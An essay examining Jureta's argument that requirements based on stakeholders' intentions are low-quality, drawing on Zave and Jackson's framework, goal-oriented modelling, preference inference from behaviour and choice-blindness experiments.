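# Why stakeholders' stated intentions make poor specifications

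## Stakeholders, requirements and specifications

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that determines what a system should do, as opposed to how to build it. Its practitioners interview clients and users, watch people at work, and read the relevant regulations, then write a document that programmers can build from. Much of this work consists of asking people what they want and writing down the answer. Ivan Jureta, a researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium, spent years developing theory to support that practice and then turned against it. *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, 2017) argues that requirements meant to capture what people have in mind are low-quality requirements. Jureta's motive was partly practical, since some of the roughly dozen software products and businesses Jureta had helped to launch had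 suffered from such requirements. Designers of AI systems face a related problem when they write a reward function, a rule that gives outcomes or actions a score, which the system learns to maximise.

The argument depends on distinguishing stakeholders, their intentional states and their stated intentions. A stakeholder is a person with a say or an interest in what a system does, such as a client, a user or a regulator. Intentional states are what philosophers call states of mind that are about something. They include desires, goals and intentions, but also beliefs, such as the belief that the bank closes at five. A stated intention is what a person says or writes about what they want. It is evidence of an intentional state, possibly very good evidence, but it is not the state itself.

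*What If People Learn Requirements Over Time?* (Burnay and Jureta, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that plans a mobile app. A customer says, "Once logged in, I must be able to make a payment without additional authentication." This is a stated intention, and presumably some desire lies behind it, but an analyst who copies the sentence into a document has not recorded that desire.

### Zave and Jackson's scheme

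The analyst's next step depends on what a requirement is. Most later work starts from the answer in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. They separate the machine, which is a computer with software for a particular job, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will notice whether the machine is useful.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift controller. The people who pay for it care about the car arriving at the right floor, but the controller can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors in the shaft. Facts about lifts connect these operations to the car's position. In Jackson's example, the sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a car whose motor has just cut out coasts upward for another 8 inches. A controller that stops the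 motor when the sensor comes on will therefore park the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor.

In that story, the requirement is that the car stops at the floor. A requirement is a condition in the world that a system is supposed to bring about or maintain. A domain assumption, such as that the car coasts 8 inches, is something people take to be true of the surroundings whether or not anyone builds the system. A specification, such as "when the sensor comes on, stop the motor", describes the system's own behaviour precisely enough to build from and test against.

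Zave and Jackson sort these statements by grammatical mood. Domain assumptions are indicative, because they describe how the world is. Requirements and specifications are optative, because they describe how somebody would like the world to be. According to Jackson, both kinds of statement describe the world after the machine is in place and running, and they differ in whether the environment or the machine guarantees their truth. A domain assumption is therefore partly a forecast, and Jackson points out that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to forecast once a new system arrives.

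With K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the condition for a good specification fits on one line:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone. If the step to R needs some further fact about the world, that fact belongs in K. (Jackson's own paper has E, for environment, where most others write K.)

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives a case small enough to check by hand, an automatic handbrake for a car:

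- R: when the motor revs up, the handbrake releases.
- S: when the variable *motor.Regime* has the value "up", the controller sets *handBrakeCtrl* to "off".
- K, part one: *motor.Regime* has the value "up" exactly when the motor revs up.
- K, part two: the handbrake releases exactly when *handBrakeCtrl* has the value "off".

If the motor revs up, the variable reads "up" (by the first assumption), the controller sets the other variable to "off" (by the specification), and the handbrake releases (by the second assumption). This satisfies the requirement R, so the specification is correct.

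The requirement R, that the handbrake release when the motor revs up, serves a larger aim, which is to release the brake when the driver wants to start. Getting from R to that aim takes two more assumptions, that the motor revs up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that drivers press the accelerator exactly when they want to start. But a car's motor also revs up when the air conditioning comes on. On a hot day, the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to move, which is dangerous, even though the controller meets its specification. Van Lamsweerde's repairs include an exception for the air conditioning and a separate button for the driver.

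The same analysis applies to the bank customer's request. R is that a logged-in customer can pay without authenticating again. S could be that when a payment instruction arrives in an authenticated session, the app forwards it to the payment system without asking for a password. K would include the assumptions that a customer who logs in gets an authenticated session and that the payment system carries out what the app forwards. R follows from S and K together.

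Zave describes the framework as a way to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. This is valuable because completion is otherwise a matter of taste or budget. But the framework takes R as given. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that draws its definitions from the 1997 paper, defines a requirement as an optative property "intended to express the desires of the customer". The formula has no term for those desires, so a proof that K and S yield R is equally valid whether R expresses them well, badly or not at all.

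### Where requirements come from: goals

Goal-oriented requirements engineering, which emerged in the mid-1990s, tries to identify the goals behind requirements. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) defines goals as declarative statements of intent for the system to achieve, where "system" includes the software and the people and devices around it. Analysts find goals by looking for words of purpose in documents, then ask why each goal matters to find broader goals and how it can be achieved to find narrower ones. They stop breaking goals down when each one can be assigned to a single person, device or program that can sense and control everything the goal mentions.

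The worked example is an emergency system in a nuclear power plant. One goal is to keep the coolant system effective. A loss of coolant would defeat that goal, so the plant needs a second one, which is to trigger safety injection if and only if coolant is lost. The software cannot detect a loss of coolant directly, but it can read water pressure. The analysts therefore split the second goal into a domain assumption (coolant loss and low pressure always occur together) and a goal the software can achieve (trigger injection exactly when pressure is low).

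The plant's documentation also forbids safety injection during normal start-up and cool-down. This conflicts with the injection goal only when pressure is low during one of those phases, so the analysts add an exception to that goal. The exception depends on which phase the plant is in, which the software can't sense either. One solution is to have an operator press a block button and a reset button at the right moments. This adds the assumption that operators will do so, and van Lamsweerde and Letier list ways it can fail, such as an operator forgetting to press reset.

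*GORO 2.0*, a paper on the vocabulary of the field, gives two reasons the approach caught on. The first is that each requirement comes with a justification, so anyone who wonders why the control room has a block button can follow the chain of goals upward to the answer. An analyst who asked the bank's customer why she wants to skip the second check would be starting to trace the same kind of chain. The second is that analysts can test whether the list of requirements is sufficient. If the lower goals and the assumptions together entail the goal above them, the list is sufficient for that goal; if the proof fails, something is missing. This test only works downward from a stated goal, so it can reveal a missing step beneath that goal but can't reveal something a stakeholder cares about and never mentioned.

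Other versions of the approach tie goals more closely to minds. In i*, a modelling language Eric Yu devised in the 1990s, every goal belongs to an agent, human or machine, and a model shows which agents depend on which others. In van Lamsweerde's summary, one agent may rely on another to achieve a goal, perform a task or supply a resource. Jureta considers this the strongest link anyone in the field has made between requirements and intentional states.

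*Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner, 2008) proposes an ontology for the field, an inventory of the basic kinds of information that a requirements document has to tell apart. The engineer classifies each statement by what the stakeholder does in making it. For a flight-booking system, "no business seat has a lower price than an economy seat" may convey a belief, which the engineer records as a domain assumption. "I want every booking confirmed" conveys a desire and becomes a goal. "I will make sure that every booking is confirmed" conveys an intention and becomes part of a plan, which is this ontology's name for a piece of specification. Liking one option more than another is an attitude and yields a preference.

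Preferences were the main addition, because Zave and Jackson's formula cannot express them. Under K, S ⊢ R, a specification either satisfies the requirements or fails. If stakeholders demand an answer within two seconds, a system that takes one second and a system that takes half a second are equally good, although everybody would choose the faster one. The 2008 version also no longer requires strict proof. A specification is acceptable when the available information supports the conclusion that the goals will be met, and new information can later overturn that conclusion.

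The sorting procedure assumes that the form of a sentence indicates the speaker's state of mind. Jureta came to doubt this nine years later.

### Four routes from mind to requirement

Jureta distinguishes four ways a requirement can come about, using a home thermostat as an example.

A designer who wants automatic temperature control at home is both engineer and stakeholder, and the designer's own desire becomes the system's goal. More often, the designer has no such wish, and may even prefer to turn the dial by hand, but concludes from talking to people that they want automatic control. The requirement then rests on the designer's belief about what other people want. A more cautious designer uses people's optative statements as the source and makes no claim about what is in their minds. Jureta reads Zave and Jackson this way. The designer can also leave wants aside, describe in business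 processes, scenarios and standard procedures how people do things, and then require the system to support them.

Jureta calls it "hard intentionality" when requirements record the designer's own wants or wants attributed to others, and "light intentionality" when they record speech or working practice. Jureta thinks the light version mostly fails to avoid guessing at minds. A goal is probably in the document because someone wants it, and if a company follows a certain process, somebody at some point must have wanted what the process achieves.

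This seems right for speech. A designer pays attention to a request because it presumably conveys a want, and the Waterloo definition makes that link explicit. The bank customer's sentence reaches the analyst as speech, and it becomes a claim about what customers want when the analyst writes "customers want faster payments" in the margin.

The reply is weaker when applied to working practice. A process may have begun because somebody wanted it, but a designer can still watch it, time it and write it down without knowing whose wishes it served, and a second designer can check the description. Watching cannot settle whether anyone wants the process to continue, and that question tends to come up again because new systems usually change how people work.

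### Passing every test

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification, or the finished system, is what the stakeholders need. Easterbrook's draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (2004) divides each into two parts. Verification covers whether the program satisfies S and whether S satisfies R if K holds. Validation covers whether the analysts found and understood all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain.

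Easterbrook's main illustration is an aircraft's reverse thrust, which slows the plane after landing but is extremely dangerous in the air. R is that reverse thrust should be available only when the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, but sensors on the wheels send pulses as the wheels turn, so S makes reverse thrust available if and only if there are pulses. K says that pulses mean the wheels are turning, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that this was a major factor among several, and the real control logic was more elaborate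 than the textbook version. But software that met S would have behaved the same way, and testing against S would not have exposed the fault.

A milder example from the same chapter is a door lock that opens with a password. It works well in an office. In a care home for the elderly, the residents cannot remember their passwords, so they share them, and the lock keeps nobody out even though it would still pass every test.

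Jureta distinguishes engineering quality, which is how well a system runs according to its specification, from service quality, which is how well it meets its stakeholders' expectations. The care home's lock has high engineering quality but low service quality. Jureta's thesis had already adopted a definition of service quality from marketing research, as the size and direction of the gap between what customers perceive and what they expected. On that definition, a meter attached to the system cannot measure service quality, because both the perception and the expectation are in the customer's head.

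Easterbrook holds that validation is always subjective, since two people may disagree about what is true of the world or about what the real requirements are. These difficulties are different, because people who disagree about the world have something to measure. The handbrake, the aircraft and the lock all failed because of errors in K, and someone could have found each error by observing a car on a hot day, wheels on a wet runway, or residents swapping passwords.

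An error in R is harder to catch. Suppose the bank builds its app exactly as specified and every assumption in K is true. Testers can quickly confirm that a logged-in customer pays without a second check. To find out whether she wanted this, they would have to compare R with her intentional state. Jureta's premise, the non-verifiability proposition, is that there is no reproducible procedure for making that comparison.

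## The argument that intentions cannot ground requirements

Jureta words the premise as "I cannot know your intentional states" and assumes it without defending it. Suppose a woman orders a coffee while out with a friend. An onlooker might conclude that she wants coffee, but she may have ordered it out of courtesy, because the friend wanted to talk. The onlooker can ask her, watch her and ask people who know her, revising the conclusion each time. If the premise is true, none of this evidence will ever turn the conclusion into knowledge.

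The argument can be set out in five lines:

1. The right requirements are the ones that accurately reflect stakeholders' true intentional states.
2. Nobody can know another person's intentional states.
3. So nobody can know that requirements drawn from those states are the right ones (from 1 and 2).
4. A system built to the wrong requirements solves the wrong problem, however well it meets its specification.
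5. So a system built on such requirements may meet its specification and still solve the wrong problem, and nobody can rule this out (from 3 and 4).

The conclusion in line 5 follows if the premises are true. Jureta goes further and concludes that requirements drawn from intentional states are low-quality and that engineers should prefer other sources, but line 5 establishes only a risk of unknown size.

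### What makes a requirement right

Not everyone in the field accepts line 1, though it sounds like a truism. Essence, a standard meant to organize software engineering concepts, states that requirements capture what the stakeholders want from the system. *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) calls this view naive, because requirements also have to take account of what is possible. For example, a bank customer may want her payments to reach a foreign bank instantly, but if that bank settles only once a day, even an accurate record of what she wants is a bad requirement.

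Jureta anticipates part of this objection and answers it with the example of a shuttle that has to land on Mars. Gravity is weaker there than on Earth regardless of what anyone wants, but Jureta holds that such facts still have to pass through stakeholders' minds, since the client might not believe them. The example is better evidence against line 1 than for it. If the client thinks gravity is the same on both planets, requirements that reflect that belief will be worse than requirements that ignore it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, gravity belongs in K, the domain assumptions, and measurements settle whether K is true.

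Partway through the paper, Jureta also amends line 1. The states that matter are now the ones people will have when they use the system, which may differ from the ones they have while talking to an analyst. After this amendment, even reading the customer's mind today would not be enough to give an analyst the right requirements. The premise about other minds therefore matters less to the argument than it first appears.

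### Six problems, and how many need the premise

Jureta lists six problems with requirements that originate in intentional states:

- Non-verifiability: nobody can check a recorded goal against the state of mind behind it.
- Uncertainty: the system does not exist yet, so the record concerns what people will want later, which is even harder to know than what they want now.
- Speculation: a new system can produce experiences that nobody has had, so people have to imagine how they would feel about them.
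- Expiry: people's wants may change between the interview and the day they start using the system.
- Distortion: what people say may misrepresent what they want, because they lie, tell only part of the story, or say things that have no bearing on what they will do.
- Incompleteness: people forget to mention important conditions, or leave them out because they seem obvious.

Non-verifiability is the premise applied to a requirements document. To see how far the other problems depend on the premise, suppose the designer who wants automatic temperature control at home builds a thermostat for personal use. The premise does not apply, because there is no second mind to know. Uncertainty remains, because the designer is guessing in June what will be comfortable in January. Speculation also remains if the designer has never lived with automatic heating. The designer might start working night shifts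 before the thermostat is ready, which would make the planned schedule out of date. The designer might also forget to write down that the heating must stay on low in an empty house so that the pipes don't freeze. Distortion is the only problem that mostly disappears, though self-deception is still possible.

Distortion is less closely tied to the premise than non-verifiability is. The premise does not imply distortion, because people could be honest even if nobody could verify it. But distortion would do little harm if analysts could compare what people say with what they want.

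Some conditions are missing from what a customer says because she has not thought of them yet. In Burnay and Jureta's version of the story, the bank's customer asks for payments without a second check, and realises only after trying a prototype that she wants this just for people on her contact list. A mind-reader at the interview would have found a condition she had in mind but forgot to mention, but could not have found this one.

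Even an engineer who rejected the premise outright would still face uncertainty, speculation, expiry and incompleteness. These are the problems a working analyst is most likely to recognise, and they support Jureta's warnings without relying on scepticism about other minds.

### The commitment to folk psychology

Jureta also argues that goal-based methods assume a theory of human behaviour. The theory is folk psychology, which people use in everyday life to explain actions by beliefs and desires. In the version Jureta quotes, if someone desires an outcome and believes that an action within their power will bring it about, they will take that action unless they have a stronger desire or a better option. On this account, the bank customer opens the app because she wants to pay a bill and believes the app will let her.

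By Jureta's account, engineers who work with goals make four assumptions:

- Beliefs and desires produce actions in roughly the way folk psychology describes.
- The vocabulary of belief and desire is useful for describing, explaining and predicting behaviour.
- Some requirements exist because stakeholders had certain intentional states and conveyed them to the engineer.
- Requirements are so closely tied to concepts such as desire and belief that it is unclear what a requirement would be without them.

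These assumptions can enter through small technical choices. For example, if a modeller defines two goals as inconsistent when people believe they cannot achieve both, the modeller has built folk psychology into the notation.

Eliminativists, of whom Paul Churchland is the best known, think the theory is false and that a mature neuroscience will drop beliefs and desires. Jureta mentions this challenge without endorsing it, and grants that the case for the four assumptions seems strong. But Jureta also appeals to doubts about whether intentional states exist, to make the premise that they are hidden look less extreme. This doesn't help, because if there are no such states, requirements have nothing to match, and line 1 fails along with the goal models that Jureta is criticising.

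The assumption about usefulness could hold even if eliminativism were true, because a vocabulary can predict behaviour well without naming anything in the brain. The modelling language i* rests on a similar idea. Yu (2023), in *Towards an Agent-Oriented Engineering in the Digital Era*, calls the i* actor an "external characterization", independent of how the actor works inside, and traces it partly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking that stance means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, because this helps to predict what it will do. Yu's example is a person who depends on a personal chef for dinner. The chef might be a human, a robot, or an app that runs the kitchen appliances, and the modeller need not specify which.

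On this view, "the customer wants faster payments" is a good description if it predicts which features she will use and which she will abandon. An analyst who uses i* this way makes no claim about anyone's mental state.

### From "not known" to "poor"

Jureta considers only one alternative to the premise. Jureta writes that engineers who use intentional concepts and reject the premise must apparently be capable of "actual mind-reading", and the paper does not pursue the idea further. This is a false dilemma, because someone can deny that other people's intentions are unknowable and hold that people infer them from evidence, often correctly and sometimes not. Jureta even quotes such an account by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study how people understand one another's speech. They describe a listener as inferring what a speaker means from evidence the speaker has supplied for that purpose.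 The intentional stance is another option, since it requires only successful prediction.

The dilemma looks plausible because "know" can mean several things. If it means being certain, the premise is true, but not only of minds, since nobody can be certain that a lift will still coast 8 inches next year. If it means having good reason to believe, the premise would be alarming, but Jureta does not provide the support it would need. Jureta's wording suggests a standard in between, on which knowledge requires a procedure that others can repeat. Minds and lifts do differ by this standard, because anybody can measure the coasting distance again. But engineers routinely act on beliefs that do not meet it, including forecasts of how people will behave once a new system is in place.

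A requirement can therefore fall short of knowledge and still be good enough to build on. How sure the engineer needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that dropping the second check is worth 1 unit to the bank if customers really want this, and costs it 5 units if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, going ahead pays off on average when

p > 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. A bank that is 90% confident should go ahead, and a bank that is 70% confident should find out more first. Neither bank is certain.

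A defender of Jureta could ask where the 90% comes from. If nobody can ever check a claim about what customers want, nobody can learn how often such claims are right, so any probability is a guess. I think this is a better argument than the one in the paper.

But the bank can collect relevant counts, such as how many customers turn the feature on, keep it on, or complain about it. These counts give the probability a basis, although they measure what customers accept and are only indirect evidence of what customers had in mind.

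In *Requirements Engineering as Science in the Small*, Singh and Chopra compare the requirements engineer to a scientist who builds a model, tests it against observations and uncovers tacit assumptions. They concede part of Jureta's case, arguing that a specification should be verifiable and falsifiable but that requirements do not lend themselves to either, because engineers can understand them only by studying stakeholders' needs.

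Singh and Chopra give the example of a lift that must safely carry at least eight passengers. The specification is that the lift does not move when its load exceeds 680 kg, so a single trip with a heavier load would show a violation. No observation can show that a lift fails to carry passengers "safely" until someone decides what the word means. Singh and Chopra still keep the requirement, but ask engineers to write down the assumption that connects it to the specification, which is that passengers are safe if an overloaded lift does not move. Another engineer might have the lift announce the overload, assuming that enough people would then step off. Writing down such assumptions lets stakeholders dispute them before anyone builds the lift.

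### Relying on what people say

If stakeholders' minds are hidden, engineers could base requirements on what stakeholders say instead, which is how Jureta reads Zave and Jackson. *A core ontology for requirements*, an earlier paper of Jureta's, had criticised their scheme as incomplete because it did not cover all the beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations that stakeholders communicate. In 2017, Jureta conceded that if minds are hidden, engineers fall back on optative statements.

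This escapes the argument if a requirement only has to match the stakeholder's words. The premise then no longer matters, because a recording can establish what the bank's customer said. But this standard is too easy to meet. Her request for payments without a second check would still count as correct after she had tried the prototype and changed her mind. It would also be impossible to detect misleading or incomplete statements, since they too match what was said.

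Zave and Jackson do not adopt this standard, since they define a requirement, according to the University of Waterloo, in terms of the customer's desires. Jackson attributes some system failures to developers who did not correctly identify the "true requirements", a phrase that makes sense only if developers must get something right beyond the recorded statement. The argument therefore applies to their scheme too.

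Their scheme does help in another way, by making the content of a requirement public. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements, and anyone can look at the environment to see whether a lift has stopped at the floor. Jackson advises analysts to build their descriptions from terms for things that people can recognise reliably. "Flight" fails this test because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can consist of two legs on different planes.

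The bank's analyst could similarly ask whether "payment" includes a standing order or a transfer between the customer's own accounts. The stakeholder's answers will make it possible to tell whether she got what she asked for, though they won't prove that she wants it. They may also reveal conditions she hadn't thought to mention.

### A strong and a weak conclusion

Jureta argues that intentions should lose their central role in requirements engineering, but the paper better supports the weaker conclusion that nobody should treat a statement of intention as a finished specification. Jureta puts the stronger conclusion cautiously in the abstract, describing intentional concepts as "less relevant (though not irrelevant)", but goes on to recommend dropping the word "goal" and writing requirements as testable hypotheses.

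Either expiry or incompleteness would be enough to justify the weak conclusion. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reach it without assuming anything about the privacy of minds. They discuss software that AI agents write and test, and call the difference between recorded requirements and stakeholder intent the requirement gap. They argue that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed, because that would mean showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour the responsible stakeholders would accept in every relevant situation.

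The argument that intentions cannot ground requirements rests on three claims. First, some of what people want is tacit, and they often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule they are applying. Second, people revise what they want when they see a system at work. For example, a stakeholder might realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Third, nobody can describe every situation that might matter.

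Krentsel and colleagues also consider replacing the stakeholder with a model that learns from past judgements. Such a model could match every recorded judgement and still be wrong about a new case. They advise continuing to narrow the gap with evidence from the deployed system. Intent remains the standard, even though no document fully captures it.

The strong conclusion needs a reason to think that engineers would do better if they gave intentions a smaller role. The premise cannot provide one, because it applies equally to every method. Even service quality depends on stakeholders' expectations, so if nobody can know those, nobody can know whether a system has succeeded, wherever its requirements came from. The other problems do give engineers reason to prefer some sources to others, such as a prototype trial over an interview. But a trial is valuable largely because it provides better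 evidence of what people want.

Jureta's own work from the same period keeps intentions in the picture. Jureta's paper appeared at a conference in November 2017, and in the same month Burnay and Jureta proposed a formula for how stakeholders come to have requirements. A simplified version is:

R = Lr(I, IS)

Here R stands for the requirements a person has at a given time, I for the information the person has picked up from past experience, and IS for the person's current intentional states. The learning function Lr turns I and IS into R. In the paper's example, a customer wants to buy a present for a friend but does not know her bank balance, so she delays and misses a good offer. She strongly wants to avoid a repeat and concludes that she must be able to check her balance anywhere. Someone who didn't mind missing the offer could have had the same experience without forming the requirement.

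Burnay and Jureta add that requirements do not already exist for an engineer to collect. This is a further problem for line 1, because there may be no settled want for a requirement to match until the learning has happened.

Jureta acknowledges that the 2017 argument consists of "theoretical claims, supported only by personal experience". The paper does not count the ventures that suffered from relying on intentions or compare them with ventures that worked differently. Jureta also calls the premises uncontroversial, which is fair if they claim only that nobody can be certain about another mind. But many people would dispute the stronger claim that no amount of evidence can ever add up to knowledge.

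The argument seems to have drawn very little published response. Burnay and Jureta cite it most clearly, crediting it with the idea that customers may imagine their requirements speculatively. Work on goals has continued, including the ontology in *GORO 2.0*. *A Vision on Intentions in Software Engineering* (2023) opens by calling intentions fundamental to the field. Like Jureta, it describes existing ways of recording them as limited, but it treats this as a problem for research to solve. Yu would extend i* to cover emotions, human values and learning, which would give mental concepts a larger place in requirements models.

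## Can anyone check what a person intends?

Engineers, economists and Jureta use "verify" for different checks, so whether Jureta is right that nobody can verify another person's intentions depends partly on the meaning chosen.

Under requirements standards such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a requirement is verifiable if someone can test, in a finite number of steps, whether the product meets it. "The app completes a payment within two seconds" is verifiable, but "The app is pleasant to use" is not until someone decides how to measure pleasantness. Testers can check a requirement that nobody wants, so this kind of verifiability doesn't depend on what anyone intends.

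Economists who study contracts care about what one party can prove to an outsider such as a judge. Suppose the bank's project manager and its software supplier both know, after a year of meetings, that the bank wanted payments without a second check. If the contract doesn't mention it and nobody took minutes, the supplier can deny it in court. Economists would call the bank's wish observable but not verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models of persuasion that use "verifiable" in a related sense, for information that a speaker can withhold but cannot lie about.

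Jureta takes checking an intention to mean comparing a statement with the person's state of mind, using a procedure that other people can repeat. An analyst's own impression doesn't count, because nobody else can use the analyst's mind to repeat the comparison.

A wish can pass one check and fail another. A judge can confirm from a signed and witnessed request that a customer asked for something, but not that she wanted it, since she may have signed just to end the meeting.

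### The coffee order, with numbers

The onlooker in Jureta's coffee example is unsure whether the woman ordered because she wanted coffee or out of courtesy to her friend. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each piece of evidence should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | she wanted coffee) / P(evidence | courtesy)

Suppose the onlooker starts with even odds (all the probabilities here are invented).

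- She orders the coffee. Both explanations predict this equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.
- The onlooker asks whether she wanted it, and she says yes. Someone who wanted coffee would say so 95% of the time, but a polite person sitting opposite her friend would also say so 80% of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, and the probability that she wanted coffee rises to 54%.
- The next day she walks past the café alone and goes in to buy a coffee. The onlooker gives this a 60% chance if she wanted coffee the day before and 10% if she was being courteous. The ratio is 6, and the probability rises to 88%.

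Evidence changes the onlooker's belief only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. The order itself was useless for this, and the direct question was nearly useless. An analyst at the bank could apply this to the customer who asks to pay without a second check. She may object to the check itself or to waiting for a text message. Asking her again will produce the same request either way, but her reaction to a prototype with an instant second check would distinguish the two.

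Jureta would answer that 88% is still not knowledge, and the previous section dealt with that reply. A more serious difficulty is that the 60% and the 10% are based on the assumption that people who want coffee tend to buy it when nobody is watching. The onlooker did not learn this by watching this woman.

### Every want fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what happens without such assumptions. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer watches what people do and infers a reward function that represents what they want. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action, sometimes with random error. People also make systematic mistakes, so a method that allows for this has to infer their wants and their mistakes together.

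A policy, in this setting, is a complete list of what a person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that more watching would add nothing. They then split the policy in two. The reward function R scores actions by how much the person wants them. The planner p is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases, forgetfulness and poor planning. A pair is compatible with the policy π if

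p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof pairs any reward function R with a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward it receives.

In their poker example, Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table include a third king and two tens. Only someone with the other two tens can beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice can call or fold. She calls. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. For this one hand, these two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

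Stripped down further, at least three pairs produce the same call:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Alice's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Call |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Call |
| Calls regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Call |

In the top row, Alice wants to call. In the middle row, she wants to avoid calling but is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. In the bottom row, she doesn't want anything. The same constructions work for a policy that covers a whole life.

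Preferring simple hypotheses does not rule out the last two rows of the table, although it is how scientists reject silly theories, such as the theory that a lift coasts 8 inches only while someone is measuring it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to generate the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because each is the policy plus a very short piece of code.

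A realistic pair probably needs more, including facts such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture with supporting arguments. They prove the other steps, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what Alice wants from the exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any realistic pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of its reward, we get another compatible pair of nearly the same length.

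The same gap sits underneath the coffee calculation. The probability of some behaviour given a want is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Bayes' rule cannot give the left-hand side a value without P(p), the observer's opinion about how people turn wants into actions.

Asking Alice does not solve this problem, because speaking is also an action. "I only wanted the money" fits a truthful planner with one reward function and a lying planner with the other. Even looking inside her head might not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants money, as long as the variable names mean what they appear to mean. Jureta thought that rejecting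 the premise would require actual mind-reading, but brains have no variable names, so a mind-reader would need an interpretation too.

This is the best support for Jureta's premise, and it identifies a real difference between minds and lifts. But it is much weaker than the claim that nobody can know what anyone wants. The theorem covers an observer who assumes nothing about human rationality, or assumes only that simpler explanations are more likely, and no such observer exists. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and they hope that a few modest ones would be enough for a machine to infer preferences too.

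Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If a bank customer takes the quick payment route nine times out of ten, then under this assumption the quick route is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than the slow one. The assumption rules out the sign-reversed explanation, but it also means the method will wrongly count any systematic habit, such as always tapping the top button, as a preference.

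### Asking the person who should know

People usually assume that speakers can at least check their own intentions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table, apparently the chosen one, and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 cases, it was the photograph the participant had rejected.

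The researchers analysed 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps at the time, or 13%. Including every swap that participants claimed in the later interview to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants missed swaps about as often when the two faces looked very different as when they looked similar. Their explanations of choices they had not made showed as much confidence, detail and feeling as explanations of their real ones, and some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

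The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports an immediate detection rate of 16.9% for a computerised version in Singapore.

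All these rates depend on people speaking up when they notice a swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice and keep quiet. They ran two computerised experiments with 64 people, swapped eight of 30 choices, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

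In the experiment with colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they had not mentioned. In the experiment with black-and-white faces, they mentioned 60% at the time but later identified only 29% of the rest. Participants' pupils widened after swaps in both experiments, including swaps they did not mention. Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

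Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they did not report. This weakens the original interpretation but does not refute it. Some later identifications must have been guesses, since more than a third of the face pairs people picked out were wrong. A computer glitch is also easier to suspect than sleight of hand. Still, the original 13% now seems to reflect how often people report a swap more than how often they notice one.

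Under either interpretation, a customer's approval is poor evidence for an analyst, but the remedies differ. Suppose the bank demonstrates its app with the wrong payment screen, and the customer doesn't object and even explains why the screen is useful. Asking her privately afterwards may reveal the mistake if she noticed it and was being polite, but it won't help if she didn't notice.

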